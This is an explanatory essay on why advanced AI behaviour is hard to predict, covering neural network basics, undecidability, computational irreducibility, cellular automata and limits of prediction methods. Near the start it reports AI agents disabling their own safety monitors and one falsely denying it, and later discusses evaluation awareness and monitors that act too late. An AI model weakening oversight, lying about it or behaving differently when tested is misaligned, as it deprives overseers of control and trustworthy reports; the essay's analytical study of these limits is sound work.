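# Computational opacity in advanced AI: why behaviour is hard to predict and what existing methods can do

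## What computational opacity is and what a prediction has to deliver

Computational opacity means that full access to an AI system's code and weights gives no quick way to learn what it will do. The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how the system turns an input into an output. Someone who has them can work through any single calculation by hand, but to find out how the system will handle a new request, they may have to run it or use a method that is not much faster. This is a problem for anyone who has to judge a system before using it, such as a developer about to release a model or a hospital about to connect one to its records.

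On 20 October 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents doing internal coding work had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that watch them for misbehaviour, and that one of them then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). AI agents are programs that carry out tasks without human involvement (Kitson, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). OpenAI had trained the models and held all their weights, but it still had no "satisfying explanation" for what they did. It had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). These possibilities lead to different predictions, because overzealous agents would do the same again wherever an instruction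 could be stretched to cover the monitor, while agents with a tendency to evade monitoring would do it wherever the monitor hindered them, whatever their instructions.

### Networks, tokens and agents

A neural network is a mathematical function that chains together a very large number of small steps. Each step, a neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and puts the total through a simple rule σ, the activation function:

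output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Suppose a neuron receives the numbers 2 and 1, with weights 0.5 and −3 and a bias of 1. The weighted sum plus the bias is −1. A common activation function replaces negative totals with zero, so the neuron outputs 0. If the second weight were −1 instead, the neuron would output 1. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

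Engineers choose a neural network's architecture (how many layers, how many neurons, which activation function) and start the weights at random values, but training determines the final weights. Stein and Raidl (2026) describe the usual training process in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones on a set of training examples. For a network f with weights w, an input x and a correct answer y, the loss might be (y − f_w(x))². An algorithm, most often a form of gradient descent, then repeatedly changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Finally, the engineers try the network on a test set of examples they kept out of training. If it does badly, they change the set-up and start over.

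A language model's training examples are pieces of text, and the correct answer is whatever came next. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In a forward pass, these numbers go through all the layers once, and the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To generate text, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass on the result. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers. After training the model to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers and on tasks where a program can check the result.

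An agent is a language model running in a loop. Some of the text the model produces is commands, for example to run a search or edit a file. Software carries out the commands and adds the results to the model's input, then the loop repeats. A task of moderate length might take 100,000 tokens. For a model that uses 100 billion weights on each token, that is roughly 10¹⁶ multiplications, which would take a person about 300 million years at one per second.

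The length of the calculation would matter less if people could read the rules it follows. In ordinary software, a programmer writes a rule ("refuse the payment if the balance is below zero"), and another programmer can find that line and know what will happen. The code that runs a neural network contains no such rules. It is fairly short and consists of instructions to multiply and add. The same code might translate Finnish with one set of weights and write malware with another set of the same size. The difference is entirely in the weights, which come from training and not from a programmer.

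*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes a network as fully transparent mathematically but largely unintelligible in meaning. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) gives an example from psychiatry. A psychiatrist who helps build a conventional statistical model of brain scans chooses features that mean something in the field, such as cortical thickness, and anyone can later ask what the model does with them. A deep network makes its own intermediate features from the raw image, and these have no names. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys calls this "representational opacity", and the 2026 paper concludes that, as a result, nobody can tell how the model accounts for what it predicts.

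The training procedure, which people did write, is a possible substitute for the missing source code. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) treats it as transparent because the rule for updating the weights is public and well understood. On this view, only the trained network is opaque, since one can inspect its weights but not survey them. Stein and Raidl disagree. They argue that even with full access to the process, researchers do not fully understand how the weights evolve, and that training has repeatedly surprised them. One such surprise is "grokking", where a network suddenly begins to do well on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training set. They trace the difficulty to the sensitivity of training to its random starting weights and its data, and to feedback between one update and the next. The two positions are closer than they look, since the rule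 for a single update is clear but the outcome of a very large number of updates is not. A substitute for source code would have to supply that outcome.

### Secrecy, expertise and long computations

People also call a system opaque when its owner keeps it secret, or when the person looking at it lacks the background to understand it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) lists the three sources of opacity in Jenna Burrell's influential 2016 analysis as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Publishing a model ends the secrecy, but although several companies let anyone download their models' weights, the people who do so don't thereby learn what the models will do. People can overcome technical illiteracy by studying or by hiring experts. In the October case, OpenAI had both the access and the experts, so the remaining opacity must have come from the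 system.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), Wood and Rebera divide that remainder into opacity in practice and opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when a competent person could follow it but there is too much to follow, or when a retrained version replaces it before anyone has finished reviewing it. It is opaque in principle when no human is in a position to understand it, for instance because its layers have no meaning that people can identify, or because it can rewrite its own program while it runs. Wood and Rebera hold that systems built on neural networks are opaque in both ways, and cite Raleigh and Knoks's "Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks" (2025) in support. But they also count a system as opaque in principle when the relevant mathematics is merely not known yet, so some of these systems could become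 understandable as mathematics advances.

Most of this literature starts from a definition that predates current systems and concerns computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowing its result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of them. Most simulations are essentially opaque to human beings because they involve far too many steps for any person or group to check. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, stresses that opacity in this sense is relative to the knower. A different kind of knower, with more memory or more time, might not find the same process opaque.

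Epistemic opacity and computational opacity overlap, but a process can have one without the other. For example, a program that adds up the whole numbers from one to a billion, one at a time, is epistemically opaque to us because no one will ever check all those additions. Yet its output is easy to predict. The sum of the first n whole numbers is n(n+1)/2, so three operations are enough to work out that the program will print 500,000,000,500,000,000. Computational opacity begins when no such formula is available. It depends on how much computation it takes to get the result without running the process, regardless of whether a person understands the individual steps.

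Humphreys comes close to this idea when he discusses agent-based models, simulations in which many simple individuals interact. These simulations produce large-scale patterns that, he says, people can discover only by running the simulation. A process that allows no substantial shortcut has the stronger property of computational irreducibility. Computational opacity requires only that the people who have the system lack a shortcut, so it can disappear if they find one. Humphreys gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Its equations are well known, but people can solve them only numerically, step by step. If mathematicians found functions that solved the equations directly, he says, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. Something similar could happen for some or all of the behaviour of neural networks.

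Greif describes another kind of opacity, which is inherent in all computing. The same few elementary operations can model a storm or a stock market, so the operations don't resemble what they model, and only the interpreted output has meaning. That seems right, but it gives no reason to expect a system to be hard to predict, because it is equally true of a pocket calculator, whose answers anyone who knows arithmetic can predict.

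### Explaining and predicting

Much of the writing on opacity is about explanation. The philosopher Anders Søgaard, for example, distinguishes inference-opacity (why did this input produce that output?) from training-opacity (why did these data produce those weights?). But a person deciding whether to switch a system on needs to predict what it will do. A good explanation doesn't always make that possible, though it often does, which makes the two needs easy to confuse.

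Stein and Raidl use the example of a ball placed on the ridge of a gable roof. Physics completely explains its fall. If the ball rolls down the left side, we can explain afterwards that it lay slightly to the left of the balance point or that a slight draught pushed it. But nobody could have predicted which way it would roll without measuring its position more precisely than anyone can in practice.

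Ptolemy's astronomy is an example of prediction without explanation. It put the Earth at the centre and had each planet move on a circle whose centre moved along another circle. No such circles exist, but astronomers used them for more than a thousand years to predict the planets' positions with fair success. Neural networks similarly often succeed at prediction and classification, while philosophers still dispute whether they give any understanding of the phenomena. *Digging deeper with deep learning*, by Beisbart, sets out to resolve this dispute.

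OpenAI could likewise learn how often its agents tamper with monitoring without first finding out why. ABC News reports that the company is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring, and a reliable figure from such tests would be useful even if the cause stayed unknown. But the figure would not be a guide to new circumstances, and that is mainly where an explanation improves prediction. Ptolemy's circles were fitted to the known planets and gave no predictions for a newly discovered one, whereas Newton's theory of gravitation applied to it at once.

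### Four things one might predict

The question "Can anyone predict what this system will do?" has no single answer because it covers at least four questions. Here, f(x, r) is the system's output on an input x, where r is the random draws made along the way, and B is a behaviour of interest, such as issuing a command that deletes a file.

| Target | Formal statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact output | the value of f(x, r) | Which words will the model write in reply to this request? |
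| Property of the output | whether f(x, r) shows B | Will the reply to this request contain a deletion command? |
| Rate over an input distribution | the probability that f(x, r) shows B when x comes from a distribution D | In what share of next month's requests will the model delete a file? |
| Worst-case guarantee | f(x, r) does not show B, for every x in a set S and every r | Is there any request in this set that makes the model delete a file? |

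An input distribution describes which inputs a system receives and how often each occurs. A worst-case guarantee covers every input in a stated set, however rare.

In practice, people seldom need to predict a system's exact output, though that is what they tend to have in mind when they call it unpredictable. A property of the output can be far easier to predict. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by hand takes hours, but the last digit of the product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so anyone can work it out in a second. Rates can also be predictable when individual cases are not. A life insurer doesn't know which of its customers will die this year but still knows fairly well how many claims to expect.

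Guarantees are usually the hardest predictions to make about a large network, but the difficulty depends on what is being guaranteed. For example, a neural network might control a drug pump, with one line of ordinary code at the end that cuts any dose above ten units down to ten. We can prove from that line alone that the controller will never order more than ten units, but not that the dose will suit the patient.

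The targets also differ in what they imply. If a guarantee holds over a set S, the rate of the behaviour is zero for every distribution that stays inside S, but a low rate does not imply a guarantee. A model that misbehaves on one request in a billion will rarely misbehave for ordinary users, but an attacker who finds that request can send it every time. A system may therefore be opaque in its exact words but predictable in some property of them, or have a well-known average and an unknown worst case. Calling a system predictable or unpredictable is not very informative without specifying the target.

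### Five requirements

Besides naming its target, a prediction must meet five conditions to be useful for decisions about a system. A method can do well on some of these conditions and completely fail another.

First, a prediction must take less computation than running the system, or else it is just another way of running it. The comparison should include all the runs the prediction covers. A thousand trial runs meet this requirement if they correctly forecast the next ten million, even though each trial takes as much computation as a real run, but not if they predict only one particular action.

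A prediction must also come before the act, and much current oversight does not come that early. In its developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI warns that its monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. How early a prediction must come depends on what checks the output before it takes effect. Wood and Rebera imagine security staff using an opaque system that flags possible threats. When it flags an unarmed person, a human looks at the video and sees the mistake, and nothing further happens. If the same system were built into a weapon that fires on the targets it identifies, a prediction of that error would be useful only if it were made before deployment.

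Third, the prediction must be accurate at the failure rate that matters, which can be very low for widely used systems. Suppose a model handles ten million requests a day and does something seriously harmful on one in a million, or ten a day. Someone who predicts "harmless" every time will be right in 99.9999 per cent of cases but miss all ten harms. A warning system that catches all ten but also flags one in every hundred harmless requests will raise about 100,000 false alarms a day, making the real harms hard to find.

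Fourth, a prediction must hold for the inputs the system meets in use. In textbook machine learning, the test set usually comes from the same pool as the training data, so a good score supports predictions about other inputs from that pool. Real users make requests that the pool doesn't cover. An agent's inputs are even harder to foresee because they include the results of its own earlier commands. After fifty steps, it may be working on files and error messages that no tester had thought of.

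Finally, the prediction must hold even when the system can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. A bridge does not carry a load better because engineers are testing it, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Products without this ability can also pass tests and fail outside them. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution properly only while the test ran. Engineers had programmed that difference deliberately, and investigators could eventually find it in the code. In a trained network, there may be no intention behind such a difference and no line of code that produces it.

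### The methods now in use

Five conventional methods supply most of the predictions that developers and regulators have. Behavioural tests estimate how often a behaviour appears by running the model on chosen inputs. Trend forecasts extrapolate from measurements of smaller or earlier models to one that is not yet tested or fully trained. Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set, so it is the only one of the five that aims directly at worst-case guarantees. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* describes mechanistic interpretability as applying discovery strategies from the life sciences to uncover how a trained system is organised inside. This method first produces an explanation, which may or may not lead to predictions. The fifth method is reading the model's chain of thought, the text it writes as working before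 it answers or acts. According to *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), this text often lays out the reasoning explicitly and can therefore reveal a property of an action shortly before it happens.

More recently, researchers have tried to deduce from a network's weights and structure how often a behaviour will occur, without sampling any outputs. The result is called a mechanistic estimate.

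## Undecidability and computational irreducibility

All these methods are ways to learn something about a program without running it on every input it will receive. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

It is obvious whether many programs will stop. One that prints "hello" and ends will stop, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number, with no condition for stopping, will not. Other programs are harder to predict. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program could check these numbers in order and stop at the first one that isn't such a sum. It would stop only if the conjecture is false, so anyone who could predict whether it stops could settle a question that has been open since 1742.

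A perfect method would be an algorithm H that takes any program P and any input x and correctly returns either "stops" or "runs forever", always within a finite time. Suppose someone had written H. A programmer could then use it to write another program, D, which takes the text of a program P as its input and does the following:

1. Use H to find out whether P stops when its input is P's own text.
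2. If H returns "stops", loop forever. If H returns "runs forever", stop.

When D receives its own text as input, it loops forever if H returns "stops", and it stops if H returns "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so it can't be the perfect method. Another algorithm may get this D right, but the same construction then produces a different program that that algorithm gets wrong. The halting problem is therefore undecidable, meaning no single algorithm answers it correctly for every program.

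In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to nearly every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of the program's text, such as its length, which an algorithm can measure.

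The proof turns a checker for B into a checker for halting. Assume that a program which never produces any output lacks B (if it has B, use the property "not B" instead), and let Q be some program that has B. To find out whether a program T stops on an input I, write a new program M:

1. Run T on I and ignore the result.
2. Run Q on whatever input M received.

If T stops on I, M then behaves exactly like Q, so it has B. If T runs forever, M never reaches the second step and produces nothing, so it lacks B. An algorithm that could decide B for every program would therefore decide whether T stops on I, and Turing's argument rules that out.

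### Deciding whether a program will do harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply this reasoning to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that returns "true" if running the program R on the input D would harm people, where D may describe the whole state of the world. They then construct a program, HaltHarm, that takes a program T and an input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then runs a procedure that harms people. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T stops, so a function that computed Harm correctly in every case would solve the halting problem. They conclude that nobody can compute a perfect containment strategy, one that blocks a machine whenever it would do harm and otherwise lets it act.

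The usual objection is that the proof covers arbitrary programs, and particular programs can still be predictable. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) raised this objection to an earlier version of the paper, and it is the main point of *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and ends is predictable, and engineers have proved far more complicated programs correct, including an operating system. CSER draws a comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but many individual statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, have been proved.

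Undecidability theorems apply only to infinite collections of cases. For a single program and input, the correct answer is either yes or no, so a trivial algorithm that always returns "yes" or one that always returns "no" will get it right, though we may not know which.

Alfonseca and colleagues try to answer the objection that engineers study particular programs rather than arbitrary ones. They assume that a superintelligent program can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program it receives as input. Whether the superintelligent program will do harm on a given input is then undecidable, even if the program is fixed and its code is known, because the input can contain any program.

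An ordinary request can satisfy this assumption. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to run a script and to delete a folder of backups once the script finishes. If the script is the Goldbach search, then predicting whether an obedient agent will ever delete the folder means settling Goldbach's conjecture. The difficulty comes entirely from the script, and a one-hour time limit removes it. Mathematicians have checked the conjecture for even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸, far beyond what an ordinary computer could reach in an hour, so the script would not finish and the agent would not delete the folder. Few useful tasks require a program that might never end. CSER similarly points out that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines.

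In practical terms, Alfonseca and colleagues conclude only that any method for deciding whether a machine is harmful will have some error rate, though perhaps an arbitrarily small one. That rules out an infallible checker for all cases, but it doesn't prevent people from estimating rates. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) claim much more in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*. They hold that undecidability and irreducibility make misalignment inevitable in sufficiently general AI, and that people should manage it by letting diverse agents counterbalance one another. But an argument from the halting problem can show only that no algorithm correctly sorts all systems into safe and unsafe. That would be true even if every system people built were safe, so the argument can't show that any given system will misbehave.

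### Finite networks and agents with tools

A trained network on its own is much less powerful than a universal machine. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, point out that a forward pass consists of a fixed number of additions, multiplications and activation functions, so it always ends. An input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values, so one could in principle run the network on each of them and check every output. Any property that a computer can check in an output is therefore decidable for such a network.

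In practice, there are too many inputs to check them all. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which allows about 10²³⁶ different images, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The obstacle is the amount of work, not undecidability, so a better method might need less work. How much less it would need in the worst case is a question about NP-hardness. The same holds for a language model with a limit on the length of its text, because it has a finite number of possible inputs and random draws.

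An agent with tools is closer to the general case because it can write to files, read them back and run code. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) describes how an agent could imitate a universal machine by using its internal states as the control unit and its environment as the memory. This requires unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A closed computer with M bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ possible states, so if it runs for more than 2ᴹ steps without stopping, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. Halting is therefore decidable for every such computer, but this method can take 2ᴹ steps, and for one gigabyte of memory that number is about 2.4 billion digits long. Melo and colleagues add that using it to check one computer requires a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to check it. The argument also doesn't apply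 to an agent with internet access, which isn't a closed computer because it keeps receiving new input.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that any fixed finite system is decidable but argues that this gives little protection. In the worst case the check is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. If the system can rewrite itself, a version of Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide, for all such systems, whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after the next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a safety certificate can only last if the system's behaviour has stopped changing.

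That conclusion depends on letting the system make any change at all. A developer could instead install only changes that are proven to preserve the property. This would also block many harmless changes that nobody has a proof for, and Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as sacrifices of generality. They are sacrifices, but ordinary software engineering makes similar ones. Compilers often reject programs that would have run correctly, because their checks could not rule out a certain kind of error. Rice's theorem allows a checker that approves only good programs, provided that it sometimes fails to approve a good one.

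Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, using operations that provably preserve it. Every resulting system also has the property, so engineers can build infinitely many safe systems without ever having to check an arbitrary one. Melo and colleagues also want every system to reach a final state within a finite number of steps.

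Their simplest design filters the output. A "judge" function checks each output together with its input, and if the output fails, the system replaces it with a default that the judge accepts. This gives a worst-case guarantee whatever the network computes, as does the line of code that limits a drug pump's dose. The check adds some running time, and the default answers may be less useful. The larger problem, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, is writing the judge. A dose above ten units is easy to recognise, but whether an email will help a fraudster may depend on facts that appear in neither the input nor the output. Ensuring that a program halts doesn't remove the need for a good judge, since a program can delete a folder and stop within a second.

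Undecidability explains little of the opacity of current systems. It rules out a checker that works for every program, but predicting a single model with bounded inputs doesn't require one. Computational irreducibility may be a more serious obstacle, because it concerns how much computation it takes to predict a single process, even when all its rules are known.

### Computational irreducibility

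A process is computationally irreducible if predicting its outcome takes as many computational steps as the process itself. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea in the 1980s and made it a central theme of his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*.

Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, illustrates a reducible process with bacteria that divide in two every generation. A program that starts with one bacterium and adds each new one separately makes 2ⁿ − 1 additions for n generations, which is more than a billion for 30 generations. A program that doubles the total once per generation needs only 30 steps, and one that calculates 2ⁿ by repeated squaring needs even fewer. The first program is reducible because we can learn its result without going through its steps.

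Wolfram's main examples of irreducible processes are cellular automata. In the simplest kind, a row of cells each hold a 0 or a 1, and at every step each cell gets a new value that depends on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of them, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The number of a rule, written in binary, lists its eight outcomes. Rule 110 is 01101110 in binary:

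| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from a single 1 with only 0s on either side, the rule produces these rows:

| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | 00000001 |
| 1 | 00000011 |
| 2 | 00000111 |
| 3 | 00001101 |
| 4 | 00011111 |
| 5 | 00110001 |
| 6 | 01110011 |
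| 7 | 11010111 |

At step 3, for example, the middle one of the three 1s becomes 0 because both its neighbours are 1, and 111 gives 0.

Some features of this pattern are easy to predict. The left edge moves one cell to the left at every step because 001 gives 1. The right edge never moves because 100 gives 0, while both 010 and 110 give 1. So after a million steps the pattern will be 1,000,001 cells wide, with a 1 at each end. The cells in between are much harder to predict. From this start they settle into a repeating arrangement, but Wolfram learned that by running the rule for nearly 3,000 steps.

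Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, so with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation. Some questions about its long-run behaviour are therefore undecidable. Universality alone doesn't establish how much work it takes to predict a limited number of steps, and Cook's construction was too slow to settle the matter. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a much faster construction and used it to prove that predicting a cell of Rule 110 after t steps is P-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no P-complete problem can be sped up enormously by using many processors at once. Smaller savings are still possible, and particular starting rows may be easy to predict.

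Most of Wolfram's other claims are conjectures. He sorted automata into four classes, which settle into a uniform state, become periodic, look random, or mix order with randomness. From experiments he inferred that most automata in the last two classes are irreducible. He also conjectured that any process, in a computer or in nature, is universal unless it settles into a constant or an oscillating pattern. Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that Wolfram gives no formal proof of irreducibility and never makes clear what counts as "as many steps". Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, knew of only one rule among the 256 that had been proven irreducible, Rule 110, and that proof rests on the rule's universality. None of these results is about a trained neural network.

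Wolfram has also said that irreducible systems contain pockets of reducibility, as Israeli and Goldenfeld report in their longer account, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. They found such a pocket in Rule 110. Certain blocks of cells can't occur once the automaton has run for a few steps, so a program that advances it a block at a time can omit them from its look-up table. For blocks of 21 cells, this shrinks the table to about 3 per cent of its full size without losing any information. Wolfram called such savings "superficial reducibility", because they reduce the work for each step but the program must still go through the steps.

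### Giving up the details

Larger savings are possible if we give up some detail. Physicists do this constantly when they calculate the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules, and Israeli and Goldenfeld tried the same with all 256 rules. Their method of coarse-graining works as follows:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells and choose a projection P, which turns each block into a single coarse cell.
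2. For every possible combination of three neighbouring blocks, run the original rule for N steps and record what the middle block becomes.
3. Apply P to the result. The coarse-graining succeeds if the answer always depends only on the coarse values of the three blocks, and never on details that P threw away.

With A for the original rule and B for the coarse one, the condition is

P(f_Aᴺ(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = f_B(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃))

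for all blocks x₁, x₂ and x₃, where f_Aᴺ stands for N steps of A and f_B for one step of B. Whenever this holds, we can run B instead of A, with one Nth of the cells and one Nth of the steps.

The cellular automaton Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and gave each coarse cell the value 1 only if all three cells were 1. The coarse cells follow Rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 the step before. Solid runs of 1s therefore shrink steadily from both ends, and a run of 3,000 will be gone after 1,500 steps. We can predict this without tracking the random-looking pattern around the run.

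They coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, including members of all four classes. The 16 exceptions are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and inversions. They didn't know whether these attempts failed for lack of computing power or for a deeper reason. Rule 154 belongs to the simple, periodic class, so a failure to find a coarse description doesn't show that a system is irreducible.

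Finding a coarse-graining can take far more work than using it. At a block size of 7 there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible projections, and Song and Grochow (2020) estimated in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* that the original method of trying them all would take around 10²⁷ years. Their method abandons a partly specified projection as soon as it breaks the condition, and it completed the search on a laptop. It found 56 further coarse-grainings between elementary rules, none at size 7, and left the same 16 rules unresolved. It is not known whether some brute-force search is unavoidable. A shortcut may therefore exist but take too much computation for anyone to find, although anyone could reuse it once it was found.

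Rule 110 was among the 240 successes. One of its coarse-grainings, with blocks of five cells, turns it into Rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0 and stays there. This means only that the block 01010 can never appear after the starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld call the result trivial, and it is trivial as a description of the automaton, but it is also a worst-case guarantee that holds for every starting row and all future time. It can be proved by hand in a few minutes, even though other questions about the same automaton are undecidable. The values of five cells depend on seven cells one step earlier, so there are only 128 cases to check, and none of them produces 01010.

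Another universal automaton, by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, is a more informative example. It has 14 possible values per cell, and its definition leaves some entries of the rule unspecified. By choosing these entries suitably, Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced it to an automaton with four values in which every cell keeps its value forever. The coarse version correctly tracks three kinds of persistent structure and leaves out the complicated activity around them.

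Israeli and Goldenfeld also tried to explain why coarse-graining succeeds so often. With blocks of two cells, they could coarse-grain about a third of the elementary rules. Grouping cells in pairs turns each elementary rule into a rule with four values per cell, yet only about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-value rules can be coarse-grained. They suggest that the rates differ because a large-scale rule derived from an elementary one still has a very short description, the eight outcomes of the original. This makes the results less encouraging for neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of separate weights. They limit their conclusion to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules.

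### How much irreducibility rules out

Tabatabaei Ghomi uses the coarse-graining results in a more general argument about what irreducibility excludes under several precise versions of Wolfram's definition. If irreducibility means that the halting problem applies, no single algorithm can predict every case, but scientists could still have many algorithms that each cover a broad range of cases. If it means that no algorithm's running time grows more slowly than that of the process itself, another algorithm may still finish first over a limited time, because the definition concerns the long run. If it means that prediction is NP-hard, that applies to exact solutions, and good approximations are often quick to find. He concludes that irreducibility guarantees unpredictability only if predictions must succeed in all cases, over infinite time or with perfect precision.

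No science meets such standards. Weather forecasters don't predict where each raindrop will land, and they attach probabilities to what they do predict. *Mastering Uncertainty* (Sornette, 2025) calls the message of irreducibility misleading for this reason. The motion of the air molecules in a room is extremely complicated, yet their pressure, volume and temperature follow the simple law pV = nRT.

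Averages are enough for most of science. The gas law, for example, works because the effects of countless molecules average out. But some decisions about AI require a worst-case guarantee, because a million harmless actions don't undo the harm of one deleted database. Such a guarantee has to cover all cases, which is one of the maximal demands on Tabatabaei Ghomi's list.

### The dispute over neural networks

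Critics of interpretability research have applied irreducibility to neural networks. They compare large networks to brains and ecosystems, which also have enormous numbers of interacting parts and both shape and respond to their environment. They argue that if an AI agent in its environment is irreducible in the same way, no study of its internal data can predict its actions more efficiently than running it in that exact environment. They cite as a warning the Human Brain Project, a European programme that set out to simulate the brain from its neurons up. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested within a year of its launch, and it never produced a simulation that could predict what a person would do.

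These critics accept that coarse-grained predictions are possible but expect them to be narrow. Fisher's principle in evolutionary biology, for instance, predicts that most sexually reproducing species will have about as many male as female offspring. Biologists can apply it without examining any genes, but it covers only one trait out of a great many.

Other researchers reply that this argument would make people unpredictable too, yet we predict one another every day from goals, habits and knowledge. Those who oversee an AI system mostly need predictions of that kind, such as whether it is trying to deceive them. These researchers also object that irreducibility makes predictability a yes-or-no question, when it is a matter of degree. Outside the conditions they have studied, chemists predict rather well and ecologists poorly, though neither can guarantee success.

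Researchers can study a neural network in ways that neuroscientists can't study a living brain. They can read every weight and every intermediate number, repeat a run exactly, and change one component and compare the results. In one hypothetical example, they find a part of the network that computes whether the model is being tested, reverse its output and see the behaviour change. The researcher who proposed this example thought it unrealistically optimistic, but computational irreducibility doesn't rule it out.

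The critics answer that reading intentions from internal data has proved very hard in neuroscience and genetics. Also, researchers have complete data about a network but not about the settings where people will use it, so an account of its internal workings that holds in every test may fail in a new setting.

The replies are more convincing on irreducibility itself. The critics offer only an analogy as evidence that trained networks are irreducible, and an irreducible system can still have predictable features, as Rule 110 does. But the critics' point about new environments doesn't depend on irreducibility. Israeli and Goldenfeld could trust their coarse rules everywhere because they had checked every combination of blocks, and the same small rule applied to every cell. Researchers who identify a circuit in a large network can check it on only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Average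 behaviour may be easier to predict. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, conjectures that knowing a network's structure can make it possible to estimate its average behaviour at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

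## Predicting agents that are more capable, noisy or long-running

Undecidability and irreducibility apply to programs of any ability. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues separately in Mind Matters' *How Do We Know What Superintelligent AI Will Do?* that intelligence itself makes an agent unpredictable to anyone less intelligent. He reasons that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person can predict its decisions.

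### A predictor less capable than the agent

The proof works for a person who plays chess without help. Anyone who could always predict a strong chess engine's next move could play that move, and would then win as often as the engine does. People who study AI systems, however, have tools. Someone with a copy of the engine can learn its next move by running the copy on the current position, without being good at chess. Running the copy takes as much computation as running the original, so the engine may still be computationally opaque. But the proof depends on the predictor needing to be as intelligent as the agent, and the example shows that someone with a copy doesn't need to be. A copy can also be useful in practice if it runs first, somewhere its actions do no harm.

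The proof also concerns exact decisions. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict an intelligent system's specific actions precisely and consistently, and he adds that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible. Properties of a decision may still be predictable. For example, a beginner who can't predict a chess engine's move still knows that it will be legal, because the software allows no other moves.

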